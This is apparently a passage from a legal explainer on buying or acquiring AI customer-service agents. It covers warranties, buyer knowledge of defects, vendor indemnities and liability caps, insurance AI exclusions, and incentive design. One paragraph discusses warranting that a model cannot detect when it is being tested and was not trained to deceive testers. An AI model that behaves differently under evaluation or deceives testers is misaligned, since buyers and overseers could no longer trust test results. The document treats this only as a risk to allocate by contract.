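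The same court faced the question more directly in *In re Dura Medic* in February 2025. The sellers had told the buyer about certain regulatory notices during due diligence but had not listed them in the disclosure schedules, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Clarifies Buyer Knowledge*. The court let the buyer claim for breach of contract, although the agreement did not address the buyer's prior knowledge. It reasoned that such a claim doesn't require "justifiable reliance", meaning that the buyer reasonably believed the statement and acted on it. The Delaware Supreme Court could still disagree.

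A fraud claim requires justifiable reliance. The buyer must also prove that the seller knew the statement was false and intended to deceive, according to McCarter & English's *Lack of Justifiable Reliance as the Deciding Factor in M&A Fraud Claims*. The extra proof can be worthwhile because most agreements don't apply their usual limits on claims to fraud.

In July 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court made fraud claims easier for buyers whose investigation was imperfect. In *Paragon Metals v. Smith*, the founder of a car-parts maker had stated that he knew of no material changes in its terms with major customers. The statement was false, according to *Del. Supreme Court* (2026), a post on DealLawyers.com. A lower court had ruled against the buyers because it found they had been wilfully blind to warning signs, but the Supreme Court reversed that part. Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger conclude in *Are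 Hints Disclosures?* (2026) that hints and red flags may not protect a seller that is actively hiding the truth. But a transcript of the agent failing the buyer's own test is much more than a hint, so it could still defeat a fraud claim.

Other places have different rules. In *Galli v. Metz* (1992), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a buyer that closes after learning from the seller that a warranty is false generally loses the claim unless it expressly preserves its rights. Canadian law remains unclear, according to Mondaq's *Sandbagging in Cross-Border M&A*. In 38% of the UK deals in the Pinsent Masons report, buyers confirmed that they knew of no grounds for a warranty claim.

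The contract can settle whether a buyer may claim for breaches it already knew about, but 69% of the agreements in the ABA study did not address the question. Another 28% allowed such claims and 4% barred them. A buyer that plans extensive testing has more reason than most to ask for an express right to claim, because it will know more about the system when it signs.

A buyer should test thoroughly and keep detailed records, even though these rules might give it an incentive not to, because it needs the records to prove what was wrong and to decide whether the agent is fit to use. For each failure, the tester should record the date, version, settings and full conversation, and whether the information came from the seller or the buyer's own test. Testers should record only what happened and leave lawyers to decide whether it breaches a warranty. If a UK seller wants confirmation that the buyer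 knows of no claims, the buyer can limit that confirmation to what a few named people learned from specified reports.

The buyer should use the contract to address any known serious failure, for example by requiring a repair and a new test before closing, because a right to claim money later doesn't make the agent safe to launch.

### Can a seller guarantee open-ended behaviour?

Sellers object that nobody can guarantee what an AI system will do. According to Mack, they argue that rigid warranties are hard to enforce because AI is probabilistic. The objection is stronger when the buyer controls much of the product. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, and that users who know their own plans may not know those limitations. Some risks arise only when several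 companies' technologies interact. A seller that guaranteed every answer would be taking on the risk of the buyer's choice of tools, instructions and customers.

The narrower warranties largely avoid this problem because a seller can check which version it tested, what its logs contain and what its staff know, even if it can't predict the agent's next answer. If the seller can't confirm those facts, that is important for the buyer to know.

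Reed Smith's proposed warranty that the model can't detect when it is being tested would cover even mechanisms that nobody intended, which a seller can't rule out. The seller could instead give an unqualified warranty that nobody trained the model to deceive testers, and limit its promise about unintended mechanisms to what it knows after specified tests. A buyer might still ask for an unqualified promise about unintended mechanisms, since a seller can accept a risk it can't measure for a high enough price, but a claim might bankrupt a small seller.

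Process and disclosure warranties leave the buyer exposed to defects that nobody knew about. Suppose the seller honestly tested 3,000 conversations, found no failures and listed every incident it knew of. All its warranties would be true, but the buyer would still have about 200 serious failures a year, costing $4 million. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* argues that disclosure matters more than allocating risk while so many questions about AI remain unsettled. That priority is reasonable for a company comparing contracts, but a buyer has to know who will pay the $4 million.

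The seller could share that risk without guaranteeing every answer by promising a maximum rate of serious failures on an agreed sample of conversations, with the system's version, filters and tools held fixed. If the promised rate is 1 in 10,000 and an independent firm tests 30,000 new conversations, an agent that just meets the promise would have three serious failures on average. The contract could count seven or more as a breach.

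| True failure rate | Average failures in the test | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 3% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 6 | 39% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 15 | 99% |

An agent that performs as promised would be unlikely to fail by chance. One five times worse than promised would almost certainly fail, but one twice as bad would usually pass. A lower threshold would catch it more often but also fail more good agents, so the parties have to negotiate the threshold.

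Mack suggests varying the strength of warranties with the complexity of the task, and offering retraining or service credits when a system falls short. The agent's seller might warrant a maximum failure rate for refunds, where it knows the tools and rules, but for unusual questions promise only honest testing and disclosure. If the buyer later gives the agent a new tool, the failure-rate warranty should lapse until someone repeats the test.

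## Indemnities, liability caps and insurance

A seller can breach a warranty and still owe the buyer very little, because most contracts contain a liability cap, which limits what one party must pay the other. An indemnity against third-party claims often falls outside the cap and can be worth far more. AI developers' standard indemnities cover copyright and similar claims but not injuries or mistaken refunds, which are a bigger worry for a shop with an AI customer-service agent.

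### Following a claim through an indemnity

Suppose a shop builds its own agent on a hosted model, and a publisher sues the shop for copying several pages of a repair manual into the agent's answers. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the allegation alone triggers the indemnity, so Anthropic would have to defend the shop even if the publisher's case was weak.

A customer seeking indemnity must promptly notify the developer of the claim. Under the cloud terms that Google (2026) filed with the UK government in January, this duty starts with the first complaint, which may arrive months before a lawsuit. If late notice harms the defence, Google can reduce what it owes in proportion to the harm. Anthropic owes nothing if late notice materially harms the defence.

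The developer then chooses the lawyers and runs the case. It may want to fight for a ruling that protects its model even if the shop would prefer a quick settlement. Google needs the shop's consent to any settlement in which the shop would admit liability, pay money or change what it does. Under Anthropic's terms, the shop can reasonably reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation.

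If no exclusion applies and the publisher wins, the developer pays the damages but not the shop's lost sales while the agent is offline. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement let OpenAI end the contract and refund prepaid fees if it could not reasonably obtain the missing rights or replace the infringing service, so a shop could lose its agent even if it owed the publisher nothing.

### What the standard terms cover

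| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Services agreement of May 2025, with service terms of 13 November 2026 | Commercial terms, which start when a customer first accepts them or uses the service | Cloud terms filed in January 2026 |
| Intellectual property claims against the customer | Indemnity, with no cap | Indemnity, with no cap | Indemnity, with no cap |
| Claims over injury, discrimination or wrong answers | No indemnity | No indemnity | No indemnity |
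| Cap on most other claims | Fees paid in the 12 months before the event | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid for the service in the 12 months before the event; $5,000 for free services |
| Claims for which the customer indemnifies the developer | Those related to its applications, its content, or use that breaches the agreement | Those related to its inputs and data, or to use that breaks certain rules | Those arising from its applications and data, or from use that breaks certain rules |

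ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, indicates that OpenAI's January 2026 agreement keeps the twelve-month cap and the intellectual property indemnity.

In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend customers against copyright claims over the output of its paid Copilot products, and later that year it extended the promise to Azure's OpenAI service. Customers were covered only if they used the content filters and other safeguards Microsoft required.

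If the agent's advice injures a shopper, none of these developers indemnifies the shop. The shop would have to show that the developer broke some other promise, and the developers make few. Anthropic warrants only that it has the authority to enter the contract and that doing so won't violate its own corporate rules. Google also warrants that it will comply with the laws that apply to its service, but a model can give bad advice without Google breaking any law.

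The customer may even have to pay the developer. If the shopper sued OpenAI over the advice, the May 2025 agreement would have required the company that built the agent to indemnify OpenAI, as it did for any claim related to the company's application. The liability cap did not apply to this indemnity, but it would normally have applied to the company's own claim against OpenAI for a bad answer.

Anthropic's customer indemnity is narrower, but its limits are unclear. The customer must cover claims related to its users' inputs, and a lawyer could argue that dangerous advice relates to the question a user typed. In October 2026, Google extended its list of forbidden uses to AI agents, according to ConductAtlas. Breaking those restrictions triggers the customer's indemnity, so a company running agents on Google's cloud should check the list again.

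A strong buyer can get better terms. In the version of OpenAI's agreement that the US General Services Administration approved in April 2026, the customer no longer indemnifies OpenAI, and the liability cap doesn't apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. A private company may find it hard to get the same terms, because it can't rely on the federal law that generally stops US agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. Even in this version, OpenAI doesn't promise to defend an agency if a citizen sues over a wrong answer.

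### What can void the cover

Google has two indemnities for generative AI. One covers claims over the data it used to train its models, and the other covers claims over what the models produce, as Google Cloud explains. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces the conditions for the second. They overlap with those in the service terms that OpenAI updated in November. A customer can lose its cover for output if it:

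- turns off or ignores the developer's filters, source citations or other safety tools
- changes the output before using it
- uses output that it knew, or should have known, was likely to infringe someone's rights
- retrains the model on data it had no right to use
- uses the output in trade in a way that infringes a trademark
- uses a preview version of OpenAI's services, or a free version of Google's

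Google's clause also excludes any output the customer uses after the rights holder has complained. Anthropic excludes patented inventions that appear in an output.

OpenAI's exclusions also apply to output that a customer combines with another company's products, and nearly every useful agent involves such a combination. The shop's agent, for example, uses the model's answers together with data from an order system. Read literally, the exclusion applies even if the order system had nothing to do with the copying. A buyer should ask for wording that excludes a claim only to the extent that the change or combination caused the infringement, as Anthropic's exclusions already do.

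The rule against changing output could also discourage a useful safeguard. If the shop's own filter rewrites a dangerous answer, the shop has modified the output and could lose the indemnity. That risk is lower if the filter blocks the answer and passes the conversation to an employee.

The buyer should check that the indemnity covers the exact model it uses. Google Cloud's list of covered services includes generally available versions of Gemini, Imagen and Veo, but not other developers' models available through its cloud. A company that downloads openly released weights usually gets no indemnity.

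The buyer has to negotiate its own indemnity for injuries and other harm. The seller of the customer-service agent might agree to cover injury, discrimination and privacy claims caused by its model or instructions, as long as the buyer keeps the agreed filters on. The buyer might cover claims caused by its own tools and product information. The contract would also need a rule for failures with several causes, such as a bad instruction from the seller combined with an outdated safety sheet from the buyer.

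### How much a cap leaves unpaid

The buyer of the customer-service agent pays $600,000 a year in fees and loses $4 million a year to 200 serious failures at $20,000 each. To recover any of that loss, the buyer first has to prove a breach of contract, but the seller may have kept every promise it made. Even if the whole loss is recoverable, the cap limits how much of it the seller owes.

| Cap | Most the seller owes | Share of the $4 million |
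|---|---|---|
| Six months' fees | $300,000 | 7.5% |
| Twelve months' fees | $600,000 | 15% |
| Three years' fees | $1.8 million | 45% |
| $5 million | $4 million | 100% |

A cap normally applies to all claims together, not to each failure. At $20,000 each, 30 failures would use up the twelve-month cap. At the agent's usual rate, that would take about eight weeks, and the buyer would bear the cost of the other 170 failures.

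The cap can be even lower in the first year because OpenAI's and Google's caps depend on what the customer paid in the twelve months before the event. A buyer that pays monthly and suffers a loss after three months would have paid only $150,000, or 3.75% of the annual loss. To avoid this, a buyer can ask for a cap based on the greater of a fixed sum and the fees due over a full year.

A higher cap doesn't let the buyer recover losses that the contract excludes. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's terms generally exclude lost profits. Suppose 200 failures each cost the buyer $20,000, including $8,000 in lost profit from customers who never return. With that exclusion, the seller would owe at most $2.4 million (200 × $12,000), even under a $5 million cap.

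A high cap is also worth little if the seller can't pay. Suppose the seller has $1 million left and ten of its customers have each lost $4 million. Under a twelve-month cap, each customer could claim $600,000, for a total of $6 million. If they share the $1 million equally, each gets $100,000, or 2.5% of its loss. With a $5 million cap, they could claim their full losses but would still get $100,000 each.

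Before paying extra for a higher cap, a buyer should examine the seller's accounts and insurance. If the seller belongs to a larger group, the buyer can ask the parent company to guarantee payment. The buyer should also compare the cost of a higher cap with the cost of preventing failures. Preventing half of them would save $2 million a year, more than three times what the seller would owe under the twelve-month cap.

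### Protecting an acquirer

A company acquiring the agent's maker has more ways to protect itself, because it hasn't paid yet. If the price is $20 million and the buyer discovers a permanent defect that makes the business worth $1.5 million less, it can ask for a price cut of that amount. The buyer keeps that money whatever happens, but it normally can't ask for more if the defect turns out to cost twice as much.

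If the cost is uncertain, the buyer can put part of the price in escrow, where a bank or another neutral party holds it for an agreed period. For example, the parties might put $2 million in escrow for 18 months. If a covered claim arises in that time, the buyer can draw on the money instead of pursuing former shareholders who may have spent their share. The escrow doesn't cover later claims.

A special indemnity covers a particular problem the buyer already knows about. If the agent once gave 12 customers' addresses to strangers, the sellers could promise to pay any claims from those customers and any resulting fine that the law allows them to cover. The buyer could still claim under the indemnity despite knowing about the leak, whereas that knowledge might defeat a claim for breach of warranty. The agreement should specify how long the promise lasts, how much it covers and who pays if the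 sellers can't.

Warranty insurance covers the buyer's losses above an agreed amount if one of the seller's warranties proves false. These policies usually exclude problems that the buyer's deal team knew about before signing, so the buyer would still need a price cut or a special indemnity for any failure it found in testing.

Walter (2026), in *Insurance Gaps Mean Tech Acquisitions Can Inherit AI Liabilities*, reports that warranty insurers examine AI warranties closely and, if the buyer has little evidence of its investigation, push to exclude the development, governance or performance of the seller's AI altogether. A buyer that tests thoroughly may therefore get broader insurance, even though the policy won't cover the failures it finds. The buyer should agree on the scope of testing with the insurer beforehand, since there may be no time to repeat the tests before signing.

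### Insurance that excludes generative AI

Many older business policies didn't mention AI, so a company could argue that they covered harm from an AI system like any other harm. Insurers call this "silent AI" cover, and some are now removing it. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for much of the US market, has issued three forms dated January 2026 that insurers can add to a general liability policy.

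| Form | What it excludes if it arises from generative AI | Effect if the agent's advice puts a shopper in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | No cover for the injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation | The form doesn't remove cover for the injury |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the part of the policy for products and completed work | Depends on whether the claim falls under that part |

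Each insurer decides whether to use these forms, and Walter gives no figures on how many policies contain them. Some have written their own. W.R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors, and people who manage benefits such as pensions. The exclusion applies even to a company's statements about its AI strategy.

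The shop would need other insurance for many of its losses anyway. General liability policies cover injuries and damaged property, but usually not a refund sent to the wrong person. The shop might have professional or cyber insurance for that, but those policies may also have AI exclusions.

An acquirer can lose cover during the deal without anyone breaking the acquisition agreement. Suppose the parties sign in March, when the seller's general liability policy has no AI exclusion. In June, the seller accepts a renewal that adds the CG 40 47 exclusion. The deal closes in July, and the AI agent's advice injures a shopper in August. The acquired company has no cover for her claim.

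Acquisition agreements typically forbid the seller from materially changing its insurance, but Walter warns that this may not stop the seller from accepting its insurer's renewal terms. The usual insurance warranty doesn't help either, because it states that the policies are in force and the premiums are paid, which would be true even if a policy excluded the seller's main product.

Buyers often miss the exclusion because they ask for policies and insurance certificates but not the list of endorsements, the documents that change a policy's standard wording. A certificate may show a $5 million limit without mentioning an AI exclusion. The buyer should ask for:

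- every endorsement, with last year's list for comparison
- the seller's answers on its insurance applications, and any AI tools it has introduced since
- notice of every renewal offer before closing, and a right to approve any new exclusion
- a warranty that no policy excludes or limits cover for the seller's AI products

A seller's answers on an insurance application can go out of date quickly. A seller that described one internal chatbot in April may have launched a public AI agent by October, and the insurer could use the difference to dispute a claim.

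Acquirers often buy "tail" cover, which lets a company report claims after closing about things it did before closing. The tail keeps the old policy's exclusions so, as Walter points out, six years of tail cover for directors and officers would extend an AI exclusion by six years.

The seller's older policies may be more useful. Many general liability policies cover injuries that happen while the policy is in force, even if the lawsuit comes later. A policy with no AI exclusion could therefore cover an injury in 2025, even though the shopper did not sue until 2027. Walter adds that the buyer could cite the insurer's new exclusion as evidence that the earlier wording was broader. Courts only sometimes accept this argument, but the buyer should at least keep the old policies.

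A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured sellers' guarantees of their AI systems' performance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for legal claims over AI tools that underperform. Armilla assesses a system first, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than expected.

Cover of this kind might not help the buyer of the customer-service agent. If the assessment finds that the agent fails in 1 in 10,000 conversations and that rate holds, the agent hasn't deteriorated, but the buyer still loses $4 million a year. The buyer would need a policy that pays for each serious failure, and an insurer expecting 200 of them a year would charge more than $4 million. Insurance is better suited to a rare, large loss, such as one caused by an update that suddenly makes the agent dangerous.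 Such losses are also difficult to insure, because one bad update to a foundation model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

### When the acquired model itself is lost

*AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by lawyers at Quarles & Brady, argues that indemnities, escrows and insurance may not be enough in an AI deal because the buyer's biggest risk is losing the model. If a buyer pays $20 million, nearly all of it for a model that a regulator then orders it to delete, a $2 million escrow would return a tenth of the price. Even a full refund wouldn't restore the year the buyer spent building products on the model or bring back the customers who left.

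Deletion orders are better evidence that a buyer can lose the model itself than the lawyers' main example, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In that lawsuit over books used for training, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion and destroy the datasets at issue. The settlement, as the lawyers describe it, did not require Anthropic to destroy any models.

How well an indemnity can make up for unlawful training data also depends on how the seller built the model. If retraining Support-Agent without that data would be enough, an indemnity could pay for the work. But if the seller trained a unique model from scratch on data it can't replace, the buyer may have no substitute to spend the money on. In that case, the lawyers' advice to verify the data before closing, and to walk away if the seller can't show where it came from, protects the buyer better than a larger indemnity. A company that only licenses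 the agent is less exposed because it can switch to another one.

### Who has a reason to prevent failures

If the seller pays for failures, it has a reason to prevent them, but the buyer has less reason to take care. Suppose the seller could halve the 200 failures a year with a $500,000 repair. Separately, the buyer could prevent 50 of the 200 by spending $300,000 on employees who check refunds. The table compares how much each would save in its first year, before subtracting the cost of the work, if all the losses were recoverable.

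| Who pays for failures | Seller's saving from the repair | Buyer's saving from the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller, up to a cap of $600,000 | $0 | $1 million |
| Each pays half | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Seller pays everything | $2 million | $0 |

Under the cap, the seller owes $600,000 whether the agent fails 200 or 100 times. The seller saves money only if failures fall below 30 a year. If the seller pays for every loss, the buyer has no financial reason to check refunds. If they split each loss equally, both the repair and the checks are worth paying for.

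Real companies have other reasons to be careful. A seller whose agent injures people will lose customers, and a buyer may face lawsuits and bad publicity that no indemnity fully covers. Conditions on an indemnity can also keep a buyer careful. A buyer that would lose its copyright indemnity by turning off a filter has a reason to leave it on, although that filter may do nothing to prevent injuries.

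The buyer of the customer-service agent could therefore ask the seller to pay half of every serious loss, up to $2 million a year, instead of paying losses in full up to $600,000. At the current failure rate, the seller would owe the full $2 million, so it would probably raise its price or insist on a trial first. If a trial showed that the agent failed only 20 times a year, the seller would expect to pay $200,000, less than the $400,000 it would owe under the $600,000 cap.
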